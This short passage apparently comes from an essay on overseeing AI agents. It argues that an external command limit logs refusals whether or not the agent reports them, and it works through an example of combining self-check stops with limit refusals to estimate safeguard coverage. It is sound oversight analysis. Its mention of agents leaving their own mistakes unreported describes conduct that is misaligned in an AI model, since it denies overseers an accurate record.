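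An external limit also provides the evidence that a self-check lacks. Each command it correctly refuses is a natural mistake that the agent missed, and the refusal is logged whether or not the agent reports it. At 1,000 tasks a day, the example agent makes about 365 natural mistakes a year. If its self-check stopped 340 of them and the limit refused the other 25, the record would support a claim of 90% coverage with 95% confidence. The developer would still need people to confirm that the 340 stops were justified and to look for mistakes that neither safeguard recognised. The record would apply only to the version of the model that produced it.
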